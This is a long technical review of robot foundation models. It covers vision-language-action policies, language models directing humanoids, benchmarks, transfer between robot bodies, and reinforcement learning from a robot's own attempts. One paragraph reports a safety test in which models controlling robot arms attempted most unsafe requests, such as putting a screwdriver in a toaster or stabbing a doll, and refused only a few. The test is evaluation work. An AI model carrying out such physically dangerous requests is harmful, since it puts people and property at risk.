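Driess and colleagues acknowledge that their policies still ignore some instructions, probably because of regularities in the data. If every recording of a dirty table shows someone clearing it, the policy can predict the right action from the image alone. Some policies in the LIBERO-Plus stress tests mostly ignore their instructions.

Ai and colleagues, who also used knowledge insulation, tested for this in *π0.7* with requests that go against the patterns in their data. In the recordings, trash goes into the trash bin and dishes go into a tub. In one test, the robot had to do the opposite and throw the dishes away. In another, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the researchers had only collected data for moving it from the fridge to the microwave. π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6 on both tests.

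On the microwave task, success depended on π0.7's picture goals. The world model that generates them started as BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter image generator. With a picture goal, the policy only has to work out which movement leads from the current image to the generated one. Web pretraining can therefore also help the robot through the generated picture, which can show the policy what food in a fridge looks like whether or not the policy's own backbone has kept that knowledge.

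Generated pictures also helped with unusual descriptions. All three models could follow "pick up the spoon", but π0.7 did better than its predecessors on requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate", and better still with pictures. Comparing π0.7 with and without pictures gives better evidence of their effect than comparing it with the older models, because it also differs from those models in its data and labels. The microwave result didn't require a new kind of movement either, since opening doors and carrying plates were already familiar.

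### The dispute over physical reasoning

Chen, Manchester and Chen (2026), in *Position*, argue that rising scores do not show that VLAs can reason about the physical world. They divide a policy's work into *semantic mapping*, which identifies the objects and the goal, and the *physical action decision*, which selects a movement that suits the weight, friction and shape of the objects and the robot's own body. They count an ability as physical if the robot adapts when these conditions change but the meaning of the task stays the same. The distinction is useful, but a trained network may not keep the two parts separate. In INT-ACT, for example, a new verb made π0 worse at completing a movement even when it had reached the right object.

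Chen and colleagues next argue that a VLM, however large, cannot represent properties such as weight, because still images and text do not record what happens when someone pushes or lifts an object. Two mugs can look identical but differ in weight. A VLM could not tell which of those mugs is heavier, but it could learn from text and pictures how heavy mugs usually are. More importantly, a VLA then trains on robot data. Chen and colleagues claim that current designs have no mechanism for acquiring physical information, but π0.7 receives earlier images and joint positions, which might show the arm lagging as it lifts a heavy mug. OpenAI's robot hand inferred a cube's size from similar evidence, though nobody has shown that π0.7 does the same with weight.

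Chen and colleagues then argue that VLA research depends on an assumption that amounts to

$$\pi(a \mid m, p) \approx \pi(a \mid m)$$

Here *m* is the meaning of the scene and *p* its physical properties, such as weight and friction. The assumption is that the policy would choose roughly the same action *a* with or without information about *p*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers don't always state this assumption. They say that claims about VLAs have grown since RT-2 while the VLM core and the tests have hardly changed, which they call "narrative drift". RT-2 is an awkward example, because Brohan and colleagues explicitly denied that web data had taught it new motions.

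Success rates don't show why a robot succeeded. It may have understood the instruction, adapted to the physics, or met a situation close to its training data. An object that is new to the robot data may also have appeared in the web data used for pretraining. And because benchmarks leave out impossible instructions, they would not show whether action training had removed a vision-language model's ability to recognise them.

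However, tests have already begun to separate these causes. INT-ACT measures reaching for an object separately from finishing the task, and MESA counts how often the robot does the wrong task. Ai and colleagues reverse the instructions but keep the surroundings familiar, which is close to one half of the experiment that Chen and colleagues propose. There is also some evidence for the physical half. When π0.7 folded shirts with an industrial arm for which it had no laundry data, it gripped the cloth from straight above, whereas human operators had gripped it at an angle on the original robot. It adapted its movement to a different body while doing the same task, which meets Chen and colleagues' own definition of a physical ability. But π0.7 had trained on other tasks with that arm, so the adaptation need not have come from web data.

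Jin and colleagues found that training policies in a simulator with almost no gravity or friction hardly reduced their success at stacking real bowls. This supports the sceptics, because it means success at that task is weak evidence that a policy has learned how bowls behave.

There is fairly strong evidence that web pretraining helps a robot understand instructions, but only weak evidence that it supplies physical skill. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a robot for "the heavier cup" when it cannot see which cup that is and would have to lift both to find out, then scoring its choice and its handling of the cup separately. Such a test should be easy to add to INT-ACT and MESA, because they run in simulators, where a researcher can change a cup's mass without changing its appearance.

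## General-purpose language models directing robots

Engineers can also connect an unmodified vision-language model to software that moves the robot. The model never trains on that robot's actions, so robot data cannot damage what it learned from the web. That may be why GPT-6.1-Sol followed instructions about unfamiliar objects better than the fine-tuned policies in MESA. But the model then has to work out movements from general knowledge, or another source has to supply the movement skills.

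### SayCan and its successors

Google's SayCan, from April 2022, is an early example. As Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* describes it, a language model divided a job such as cleaning up a spill into small steps, and its general knowledge ruled out using a placemat as a rag. But the language model received no images, so it could propose picking up a rag that was in another room. SayCan therefore multiplied two numbers for each skill *k* in a fixed list and carried out the skill with the highest product:

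$$p(k \text{ is a useful next step} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(k \text{ succeeds} \mid \text{current state})$$

The language model supplies the first number, which is the probability it assigns to the skill's description as the next step. A separate network estimates the second from the camera image. Suppose someone has spilled coffee and the sponge is by the sink, across the room (the numbers are invented):

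| Skill | Usefulness | Chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Go to the sink | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the mug | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

The robot goes to the sink, where its chance of picking up the sponge might rise to 0.8, making that skill the best choice. If it had chosen skills only by usefulness, it would have tried to pick up a sponge it couldn't reach, and choosing only by chance of success would have meant going to the sink whatever anyone asked.

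Another approach from 2022, "code as policy", is less restrictive than a fixed list of skills because the language model writes a program that calls functions for seeing and moving, and can add its own loops, conditions and geometric calculations. Cuarto Poder's *Dan cuerpo a Openclaw* reports that Gemini was the best model at programming robots on CaP-X, a recent benchmark of this approach. On some tasks, a system built for the benchmark beat models trained to control movement directly. Goldberg, who worked on CaP-X, hopes that such programs can combine the reliability of conventional engineering with the generality of VLAs.

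Newer systems also report results back to the language model. The planner prompt in *Advancing Omnimodal Embodied Agents from Isolated Skills to Everyday Physical Autonomy* (2026) instructs the model to choose exactly one action, such as going to a room or switching on a light, then wait for the result and plan again. The prompt calls this "half-open-loop mode". Each answer must state what is visible, which steps are complete and why the next one is necessary. The model receives nothing new during an action, so if a mug starts to slip, the skill carrying out the action has to respond.

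### HomeBody

Many humanoids have three layers of control: a vision-language model (VLM) interprets the instruction, a vision-language-action model (VLA) turns it into movement commands, and a controller coordinates the body. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), at Stanford and Caltech, removed the middle layer in *HomeBody*. They had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra direct a Unitree G1, a humanoid about 1.3 metres tall, using five skills: navigating, picking up an object, placing it, opening a drawer and taking an object out of a drawer.

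The robot first explored an unfamiliar kitchen while Astra chose where to look. Astra then used the camera images, laser scans and joint positions to build a simulated copy of the room. Software aligns this copy with the robot's map and links each stored image to where the robot took it. If someone asks for medicine that is out of sight, Astra can find the drawer in an old image and send the robot back there.

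To pick something up, Astra supplies only a point in the current image and a choice of hand. 雷峰网's *GPT-6 丝滑「上身」宇树 G1，斯坦福把机器人控制链封装成了一套「专属 API」* describes what happens next:

1. One network separates the object at that point from its background, and another estimates its distance from a pair of camera images.
2. Conventional software calculates a grasp and plans a smooth path for the arm, checking the whole path for collisions.
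3. As the arm moves, a tracker follows the object and corrects the path, because the robot's body and head camera move too.
4. If the hand closes on nothing, the skill tries another grasp or another standing position, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If the skill still fails, it sends the reason to Astra, which can move the robot, choose another target or change the order of the steps.

The arms and hands receive 250 commands a second and the whole-body controller updates 50 times a second, but Astra takes seconds to answer. Because Astra runs outside these fast loops, its delays cause pauses between skills rather than errors mid-reach.

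The team has shown two tasks in a single laboratory kitchen, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf*. In one, the robot gathered coffee bags on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled milk and juice cartons. In the other, it fetched medicine from a drawer, handed it to a person and threw away a carton. The videos are mostly sped up, by as much as 14 times during the drawer task, which included failed attempts. Two successes are weak evidence of reliability, because even if nobody selected the videos, a system that failed half the time would complete two tasks in a row a quarter of the time.

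Huh and colleagues say that HomeBody needed no training data from the kitchen and no additional policy learning. But it relies on previously trained networks for segmentation, distance and tracking, and on a whole-body controller trained with reinforcement learning in simulation. Engineers also designed the drawer skill, in which the robot hooks the handle and walks backwards. Astra can rearrange these skills but can't supply a missing one, so the robot can't reliably wipe a table.

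### People and language models with the same robot

A failure in HomeBody could come from Astra or from any of the software below it. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) made the language model's share of failures easier to measure by using a robot vacuum cleaner that needs hardly any motor skill. The robot has a camera and a laser distance sensor. The model could drive it forwards, turn it, send it to given coordinates, take pictures and exchange messages with people (Jacobs, *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world*). Andon Labs ran the tests in an office and divided "pass the butter" into six tasks, including finding a package in the kitchen and inferring which delivery was most likely to contain butter.

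The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, while people averaged 95% under the same conditions. The robot and its commands were therefore good enough for nearly all of the tasks, so most of the gap must come from how the models used them.

The models did worst when they had to plan several movements through space. One turned on the spot several times and made no progress. Another, when its battery was running low and the charging dock appeared to malfunction, produced long, dramatic monologues instead of a practical solution. Additional training in reasoning about physical scenes, as in Google's Gemini ER 1.5, did not raise the score.

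All these models date from 2025, and newer ones are probably better at navigation. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), published in November, nine newer models directed a simulated G1. In every navigation trial, they walked it to the goal without moving any of the packages on the way. But they had practised the task beforehand, could write code, and did not have to identify which package held the butter.

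### Planning compared with physical execution

Google scored SayCan's planning and execution separately. On 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, the robot chose a suitable sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed the job 74% of the time. About 60% of the failures therefore began with a bad plan, and the rest with a skill that failed.

In more recent tests, execution is often the larger problem. Artificial Analysis gave each of nine models five practice attempts per task, let it keep its notes and code, and then scored it on ten new scenes. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of HomeBody's model, got full marks for playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, so it could manage some precise movements. Yet the nine models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts,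 and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

Loading a washing machine takes much less reasoning than finding checkmate, another of the tasks, so a lack of understanding is an unlikely explanation. Grasping was a persistent problem. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that whenever the robot successfully moved a box to a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it. This sensibly avoids using the fingers, but it is unlikely to work for a sock. In a separate test with a breakable dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, although they had been told it was fragile.

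Robots' Last Exam comes closer to a controlled comparison, because the same models attempted the same jobs with and without a robot's body. According to Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn*, nine models attempted 16 complete workflows in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. With free-moving grippers and a movable camera, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 completed five workflows, Claude Opus 5.5 two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When they had to use a simulated two-armed robot, with its limited reach and joints, no model completed any. The models had the same knowledge of the tasks in both conditions, so the body's constraints probably caused the drop. The differences for Opus and Astra are too small to show much, but Fable's fall from five to zero is more persuasive.

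When the testers divided the work into separate tasks with prepared starting states, Fable completed 46 of 80, or 57.5%. Models may have trouble keeping track of long jobs, as Kiến Thức infers from the gap between separate tasks and whole workflows, but the gap alone doesn't establish this. If each step succeeded 57.5% of the time, independently of the others, even a model that remembered its progress perfectly would complete a five-step workflow only about 6% of the time.

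On RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, GPT-6 Astra did well on tasks that mainly required understanding, such as arranging numbered tiles to make the largest possible number, but struggled with precise work. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports the opposite pattern for the best specialised robot models. This fits the earlier evidence that web pretraining helps more with instructions than with physical skill.

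Simulation probably also overstates the models' abilities. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* describes an experiment in which three coding agents each had to get a robot to push a T-shaped block into position. All three succeeded in simulation, but only one succeeded on the physical robot.

### Telling the errors apart

A carton may end up on the floor instead of in the bin because the model misjudged where the bin was, because it failed to track that the lid was still closed, or because the gripper dropped the carton even though the model chose the right action. Each error needs a different fix.

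HomeBody reduces errors in spatial judgement by measuring distances. When Astra reconstructed a room from ordinary video alone, it had to estimate the room's size from how it looked, whereas laser scans gave it measured dimensions. Astra doesn't have to estimate distances in tasks that need only a point in an image.

To avoid errors in tracking progress, the system needs a memory of completed steps and accurate reports from the skills. If a grasping skill reports success after the carton has slipped out, even a perfect planner will send an empty hand to the bin. A new camera image can correct the mistake if the model checks the hand before continuing.

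*HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home, leaves out low-level control, so failures mostly reflect decisions about what to do and where to go. Its robots follow calculated positions and take hold of objects at marked points. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) also simulates household tasks but leaves much more of the control to the program that a model writes. The program sets 20 numbers 50 times a second, including walking speed and pelvis height, while a fixed controller handles balance. Some tasks fail if an object falls to the floor, and success requires the goal to hold for a full second. A low score on *BiGym 2.0* could therefore reflect poor grasping even if the model planned the task correctly.

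### Credit for the model and credit for the controls

Comparing different models on the same robot shows how much the model contributes. Artificial Analysis used the same simulated body, balance controller and tasks for every model, and tested two versions of three of the model families. The scores are out of 100 and include partial credit.

| Model family | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
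| Astra (GPT-6, then GPT-6.2) | 46.1 | 71.0 |
| Sol (GPT-6.1, then GPT-6.2) | 33.1 | 53.7 |
| Claude Fable (5.1, then 5.2) | 29.1 | 57.5 |

Each model family gained more than 20 points with no change in the robot, so the model clearly affects performance. But the models had to write and debug their own control code during practice, so some of the gain may come from better programming rather than a better understanding of objects.

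The controls can matter as much. Robocurve, an organisation that tests robot models, had Astra stand three bottles upright with physical robot arms. With the original controls, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and took a median of 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let Astra adjust the arms' speed and send several commands in a single response. With the same allowance of model calls, Astra succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts and took a median of 4 minutes. If the controls had made no difference, all five failures would have fallen in the same group of ten only about 3% of the time. The average cost of running the model fell from $164.34 to $12.72 per attempt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is itself built on a language model, helped develop the new tools.

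The language model also usually has to decide whether the robot should do a job at all, since a pouring skill works equally well with water and bleach. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes another Robocurve test, in which models received five unsafe requests, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of the 80 others, and GPT-6 Astra refused only 2 of 100. The doll request was the only one that named a violent act and the only one with a human-like target, so the test cannot show which of these led Fable to refuse. Astra completed 60 of the 97 tasks it attempted and Fable 34 of 80, so failed attempts prevented more unsafe outcomes than refusals did.

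Roboticists disagree about whether general models will eventually replace specialised policies. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich told Understanding Robots that a single large model could plausibly both reason and act well. Zeyu Shen of Princeton thinks Astra is too slow and reacts too little to sudden changes. Astra is also too large to run on a robot, which would need a small local model in case the internet connection failed. HomeBody weakens the case for a VLA between the planner and the skills, but only for slow tasks whose skills already exist. π0.7 produces a new action chunk every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Astra made a median of 15 calls in 107 seconds in its attempts to stab the doll, or about one every seven seconds.

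## Transfer from one robot body to another

Moving a policy to a new robot is the most direct test of whether the body matters, because the task, the objects and the instruction can stay the same while the body changes. If a body is only another source of data, a policy that has learned to fold shirts with one pair of arms should need little or no folding data from another pair. The policy should fail if it has learned only the movements that fold a shirt with the first pair. The test rarely isolates the effect of the body completely, because a new robot usually has its cameras in new places too.

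### What differs between arms

*OmniAct* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists the properties of two arms that many laboratories use. The Franka Panda weighs 18.3 kg and reaches 1.21 metres, while the OpenYAM weighs 3.6 kg and reaches 0.76 metres. With both arms fully extended, turning the shoulder by 0.1 radians (about 6°) moves the Franka's hand 12 centimetres and the OpenYAM's less than 8. If a policy sent both arms the same joint commands to reach for a mug, at least one would miss.

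Arms also differ in their number of joints. A six-joint arm can usually reach a given gripper position and orientation in only a few ways, while a seventh joint lets the elbow move as the gripper stays still. A heavier arm takes longer to start and stop. Changing the length of the fingers changes where they touch an object, and moving the wrist camera changes every image it takes. Timing can differ too. A π0.7 action chunk lasts one second on most of Physical Intelligence's robots but 2.5 seconds on its UR5e industrial arms, which take only 20 commands a second.

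*Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) points out that robots that look alike can respond differently to the same command, so a policy that identifies its body from camera images may mistake one robot for another.

### A common format for actions

One model can control several arms only if it has a way to write down actions for all of them. The simplest is a list of joint commands long enough for the robot with the most joints, with the unused places left blank. Another is to command the gripper's position and orientation, which every arm has. If *q* stands for the joint angles of body *b*, the gripper's pose is

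$$x = f_b(q)$$

The policy outputs *x*, and conventional software for each robot finds joint angles that produce it. Another option is for the policy to output a learned code. *Cross-Hand Latent Representation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses one code for several robot hands, with a separate decoder for each hand, and reports better results than with raw commands.

Gripper poses sometimes transfer very well. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), a model trained on a six-joint UR3 arm succeeded in 63.9% of attempts on that arm and 62.2% on a seven-joint Flexiv arm. The researchers left out the external camera, which removed one difference between the two set-ups. But in *π0.7*, Ai and colleagues compared joint commands with gripper poses for their two previous models and found no substantial difference in transfer. A shared format may not be enough, because the software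 can solve the equation for the joint angles only if the arm can reach the pose. Even when it can, the policy does not learn from the solution that a longer arm would do better to approach from another side.

### Open X-Embodiment

The 2023 Open X-Embodiment project was the first large attempt to pool robot data across bodies. Many laboratories contributed existing datasets, and the project converted the actions to seven numbers for the gripper's movement, rotation and opening. It did not align the coordinate systems, so the same seven numbers could produce different motions on different robots.

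The researchers retrained RT-1 and RT-2 on the mixture. In laboratories with small datasets, the retrained RT-1 succeeded about 50% more often than the methods those laboratories had developed for their own robots. The retrained RT-2 did about three times as well as the original on skills that appeared in another robot's data but not in its own robot's.

Every robot in these tests had contributed data to the pool, so the gains show that data from other bodies can improve performance on a familiar one. They do not establish whether a policy can control a body it has never encountered. The pool also included only 22 kinds of robot, which is a small sample of bodies.

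### π0.7 on new pairings of task and robot

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 and its two predecessors on robots with which they had collected no data for the task. The table lists the tests from the most similar bodies to the least similar. The "small robot" has two light arms fixed to a table, and the UR5e arms are longer and much heavier.

| Task | Robots with data for the task | Robot in the test | Result |
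|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a table | Several, including mobile and one-armed robots | Small robot | All three models did well |
| Putting a pouch in a backpack; nesting food containers | Two UR5e arms | Small robot | π0.5 did badly; π0.6 and π0.7 did well |
| Putting shirts in a grocery bag | Small robot | One UR5e arm | π0.7 did much better than the others |
| Folding towels and shirts | Small robot | Two UR5e arms | π0.7 succeeded, and did better still with generated picture goals |

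In the third test, π0.7 had to change its method. On the small robot, one arm holds the bag open while the other puts the shirt in. The UR5e has no second arm to hold the bag, so π0.7 lowered the shirt in from above, which the UR5e is tall enough to do.

Folding needs more precision. The UR5e arms stand at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, and Ai and colleagues consider them poorly suited to precise grasps. The robot had to fold a T-shirt that started flat on the table. It earned one point for each of three folds if the edge landed within five inches of the intended line, and up to three more for the quality of the result. Only a score of six counted as success.

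For comparison, ten of the company's operators did the same task by teleoperation. They were among its most experienced 2%, averaging 375 hours across all robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e arms before. Each made three attempts without practising first.

| | Success rate | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| π0.7 with picture goals | 80% | 85.6% |
| Ten operators | 80.6% | 90.9% |

π0.7 and the operators had nearly equal success rates, but π0.7's failed attempts scored lower. Since every success scores 100%, the overall averages imply that failed attempts earned about 28% of the points for π0.7 and about 53% for the operators.

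There are reasons to be cautious about the match. Ten people made three attempts each, but no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 80.6%, so the published figures contain a small error or an unexplained extra attempt. Ai and colleagues do not give the number of attempts by π0.7. If it was also 30, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from about 63% to 90%. The operators were also controlling an awkward arm remotely, so the study does not compare π0.7 with a person folding a shirt by hand.

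### The changed grasp

The way π0.7 picked up the shirt is better evidence of adaptation than its success rate. It kept the gripper vertical, which suits the position of the UR5e arms, whereas operators of the small robot often tilted the gripper to press the fabric against the table. A policy that replayed the gripper movements from the folding demonstrations would have tilted the gripper too.

This is evidence against simple copying, but it doesn't show that π0.7 derived the new grasp from the arm's geometry. The model may have learned how these arms usually grip from other tasks done with them, such as packing the backpack, and combined that grasp with a familiar sequence of folds. The generated goal images may also have helped by showing a plausible grasp for the robot in view.

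One company built the model, chose the tasks and ran all these tests on its own robots. As with the air fryer, related examples may also appear elsewhere in the training data. The result is strong evidence of transfer to a new pairing of task and robot, but much weaker evidence of transfer to a robot absent from the training data.

### Actions written as sentences

Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, tested that harder case. They suspected that VLAs transfer badly because training makes a vision-language model predict action tokens unlike anything in its pretraining. Their method, language-action pre-training, uses ordinary words instead:

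1. Software adds up the gripper's movement over a chunk of 16 steps.
2. It rounds the result to whole centimetres and degrees and writes a sentence such as "move forward 5 cm".
3. The vision-language model learns to predict the sentence. Half of the sentences give directions relative to the robot's base and half relative to its gripper.
4. A separate action expert learns the exact continuous commands, with its gradients blocked from the language model as in knowledge insulation.

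The sentences matter only in training. When the robot runs, the action expert produces the commands and the model writes no sentences at all.

Zha and colleagues ran the resulting model, LAP-3B, on three robots that were not in its training data: a Franka arm with a new gripper and wrist camera, a six-joint YAM and a seven-joint Kinova. Each robot did two tasks, such as pulling a tissue from a box or pouring from a bowl, with 20 attempts per task. LAP-3B succeeded more than half the time on average. Five published VLAs never succeeded on these robots. One of them, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on Franka data, had matched LAP-3B on the familiar robot.

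The models in that comparison differ in many ways, so Zha and colleagues also trained a copy of π0.5's design on the same data as LAP-3B, changing only the format of the actions. The copy used action tokens instead of sentences and succeeded about half as often as LAP-3B on the new robots. LAP-3B's error in predicting actions on unfamiliar robots was only about 10% lower (0.151 versus 0.168), which is another case where prediction error is a poor guide to success.

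About 85% of LAP-3B's training examples came from DROID, a dataset recorded with Franka arms, so one of the three "unseen" robots was an arm already in the training data, with a different gripper and camera. The tasks were simple, and for harder ones, such as hanging a roll of tape on a rack, Zha and colleagues still needed demonstrations on the new robot.

Fan and colleagues got less favourable results when they tested the published model independently. It succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts on a Franka and failed all 20 on an OpenYAM with narrow fingertips, mostly while trying to pick up the object. They cite a 30% success rate for the model on a standard YAM. A moderately different arm and gripper may therefore be enough to prevent transfer.

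### Training on generated bodies

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) tested in simulation whether training on varied bodies helps with walking, since building a thousand real robots would be impractical. Its 1,012 robots had two, four or six legs and differed in size, leg proportions, number of knees and range of joint movement. The researchers trained a separate expert for each body by reinforcement learning, then trained one policy to imitate the experts. This policy also received a description of each joint.

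One study held back a fifth of its robot bodies for testing and varied how many of the others the policy trained on. As the share used for training rose from 5% to 100%, the average reward on unfamiliar bodies rose from 18 to nearly 30. Four- and six-legged robots stopped improving at about 100 training bodies, while humanoids, which fall over more easily, were still improving when all the training bodies were used. *H-Zero* (2025) also found that training on more varied humanoids improved performance on new ones.

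More bodies also mean more data, so the researchers ran a control. They kept only 5% of the bodies, about 40, and added more recordings of those, but the reward soon levelled off. Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added demonstrations from places already in their policy's training data.

Without further training, the final policy could control two physical robots as they walked, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and, less well, the humanoid H1. When the researchers restricted one of the Go2's rear knees, the robot walked with a stable limp. But the simulated training covered only flat ground, and the simulated bodies did not vary in how their mass was distributed.

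Fan and colleagues applied the idea to arms on a far larger scale. They generated random designs and kept about one in 250, discarding those that collided with themselves or could not reach typical grasps. They then used planning software to record tasks in simulation with the remaining designs. The corpus has about 1.03 million recordings from 800,000 bodies. Their policy, OmniAct, receives the position and axis of every joint as seen from each camera, so it can relate the arm's shape to the objects in view.

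OmniAct succeeded in 63.0% of 2,000 simulated attempts in which both the arm and the scene were new. When trained on half as many bodies, it succeeded in 56.5%, and when trained on an eighth as many, about 100,000 bodies, it succeeded in 36.2%. Most bodies contributed a single recording, so removing bodies also removed data. Unlike the walking study, this study did not control for the amount of data, so some of the drop may come from training on fewer scenes and objects.

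A second comparison isolates the description of the body. Fan and colleagues trained a similar policy on the same data without it. In simulation the loss was small, from 63.0% to 57.9%. On physical arms it depended on how unusual the arm was:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Franka | OpenYAM |
|---|---|---|
| OmniAct | 14 | 13 |
| Same data, no description of the body | 11 | 0 |
| MolmoAct2, in versions trained for each arm | 14 | 7 |

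The OpenYAM has a shorter reach than almost 99% of the generated arms. A policy can apparently infer an arm's shape from images when the arm resembles many it trained on, but needs to be told the shape when the arm is at the edge of the training range. With 20 attempts each, OmniAct's lead over MolmoAct2 on the OpenYAM could be due to chance, but a difference of 13 successes to 0 could not.

OmniAct also changed its grasp to suit the body. When an object lay at the limit of a short Lite6 arm's reach, OmniAct approached it from the side, almost level with the table. With the OpenYAM, which could easily reach the same distance, it approached from above. Unlike π0.7, OmniAct had trained on demonstrations that the planner fitted to each body, so its flexibility is less surprising.

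### Skills that transfer and skills that don't

Fan and colleagues also ran the Franka version of π0.5 on a simulated Franka and on their unfamiliar generated arms. The two tests used different scenes, so small gaps mean little, but the differences between tasks are large.

| Task | Success on the Franka | Success on unfamiliar arms |
|---|---|---|
| Closing | 73.4% | 69.2% |
| Opening | 43.1% | 23.6% |
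| Picking up and placing | 17.2% | 5.1% |
| Picking up | 29.5% | 1.9% |

Closing something usually takes only a push, which still works if the gripper is a few centimetres off. The policy almost always failed at picking things up, which requires a finger on each side of the object. MolmoAct2's Franka version shows the same contrast, as its success rate fell from 27.4% to 1.5% for picking but only from 76.3% to 60.0% for closing.

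Placing the gripper precisely is thus the skill most closely tied to the body. It transferred when the policy had already controlled the new arm in other tasks, as with π0.7, or had trained on a great many other arms, as with OmniAct. With LAP-3B, it transferred to some new arms but not to the OpenYAM. Knowledge of what to do next transfers more easily, but it can also fail to transfer. In one sorting test on the YAM, the policies that Zha and colleagues trained for comparison moved straight to the basket without picking anything up.

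General-purpose language models offer a partial comparison because they are not tied to a particular arm. In Fan and colleagues' tests of picking, placing and opening, GPT-6 Astra succeeded with unfamiliar arms 41.1% of the time, compared with 10.1% for π0.5 and 64.7% for OmniAct. Astra often failed at first and then tried another approach, and its success rate rose to 54.8% when it was allowed twice as many steps. Retrying can make up for some of a policy's imprecision on a new body, as long as the failed attempt leaves the object within reach.

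## Robots that learn from their own attempts

When GPT-6 Astra failed to pick something up with an unfamiliar arm, it often tried another approach, but the failure didn't change the model itself. With reinforcement learning, a policy's failures become training data. The policy's own actions now determine which situations it learns from, including those that follow its mistakes. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), which announced a robot trained this way, points out that a policy that simply copied its own runs would learn to repeat those mistakes. A person or an automated method therefore has to separate the good actions from the bad.

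### One round of practice

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a training method called Recap. It starts from a VLA that has already learned a task from demonstrations. For a robot that makes espresso, one round runs like this:

1. The robot tries to make a double espresso within 200 seconds. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over if something goes wrong.
2. A person judges the result. Spilling the coffee counts as a failure, and so does dropping the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the ground coffee.
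3. Someone puts everything back in place for the next attempt.
4. After a batch of attempts, engineers retrain the policy on all the data collected so far. They start from the original pretrained model each time, because they found that this prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds.
5. The new policy makes the next batch of attempts.

### The cost of an attempt

A robot that practises in simulation can make far more attempts. In *Where Success Breaks*, Chen, Cao and Shou (2026) had a policy practise in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of their robot and its table. For a task such as plugging in a connector, their settings imply 61,440 attempts (128 × 8 × 60) of up to 40 seconds each. The attempts and the training together took 24 hours on four H200 processors.

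Suppose a physical robot made the same attempts, and a person needed 20 seconds to reset the scene after each one. The table assumes a wage of $20 an hour, a $30,000 arm that lasts 10,000 hours, and processors that rent for $3 an hour.

| | One physical robot | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Making the attempts | 683 hours | 24 hours |
| Resetting the scene | 341 hours | Almost nothing |
| Supervision | $20,480 | None |
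| Wear on the arm | $3,072 | None |
| Processors | Extra, for training | $288 |
| Elapsed time | 128 eight-hour days | 1 day |

The physical robot costs about 80 times as much as simulation, even without counting breakages or processors. Simulator users can go faster by renting more processors, but a robotics laboratory needs more arms, space and people.

Robots that practise on hardware therefore have to learn from fewer attempts. Chen and colleagues discarded each batch of simulated attempts after using it, while Amin and colleagues kept every attempt for later rounds. Their robots made 300 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts in each of two rounds. With a limit of 200 seconds per attempt, the two rounds took at most about 33 robot-hours, divided among four robots. For assembling cardboard boxes, the robots made 960 attempts a round with a limit of ten minutes each, so two rounds could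 take up to 320 robot-hours. Retraining added an average of about 200 H100-hours per round, according to Amin and colleagues' conference version (2026).

### Corrections from an operator

In Recap, an operator who sees a mistake can take over by teleoperation and recover from it, which is a practical form of DAgger.

Recap treats every correction as good, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that people do not always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the run. The operator also has to notice the problem in time. Corrections help fix large mistakes and show the policy solutions it would not find by itself, but they are less useful for making a movement slightly faster or smoother.

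Amin and colleagues tested whether the policy's own runs were necessary by training one version on demonstrations and corrections alone. It folded T-shirts and shorts less well than the version that also trained on autonomous runs. They report that the relative value of the two kinds of data depends on the task.

### Estimating whether an action helped

A robot that picks up a portafilter at the wrong angle may fail to lock it into the espresso machine half a minute later. If training corrected only the last movement, the policy would keep making the same bad grasp. Working out which actions caused a result is called *credit assignment*.

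Recap does this with a *value function*, a second network that estimates from the camera images how well a run is going. Each time step costs 1 point, successful completion costs nothing more, and failure brings a large penalty. In a run that is sure to succeed, the value V is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. For a step in the middle of a run, the *advantage* of the robot's action is

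$$A_t = -50 + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

where o is the observation and 50 steps last one second.

Suppose the value function estimates that 1,000 steps remain. If the estimate one second later is 950, the robot is progressing as expected and the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0. If a good grasp lowers the estimate to 900 instead, the advantage is +50, and if a bad grasp raises it to 1,100, the advantage is −150. The bad grasp gets a negative advantage before the robot reaches the espresso machine, provided similar grasps led to delays or failures in earlier runs. In one recorded run, the value fell when the robot's arm swung up and crumpled a shirt it had already folded.

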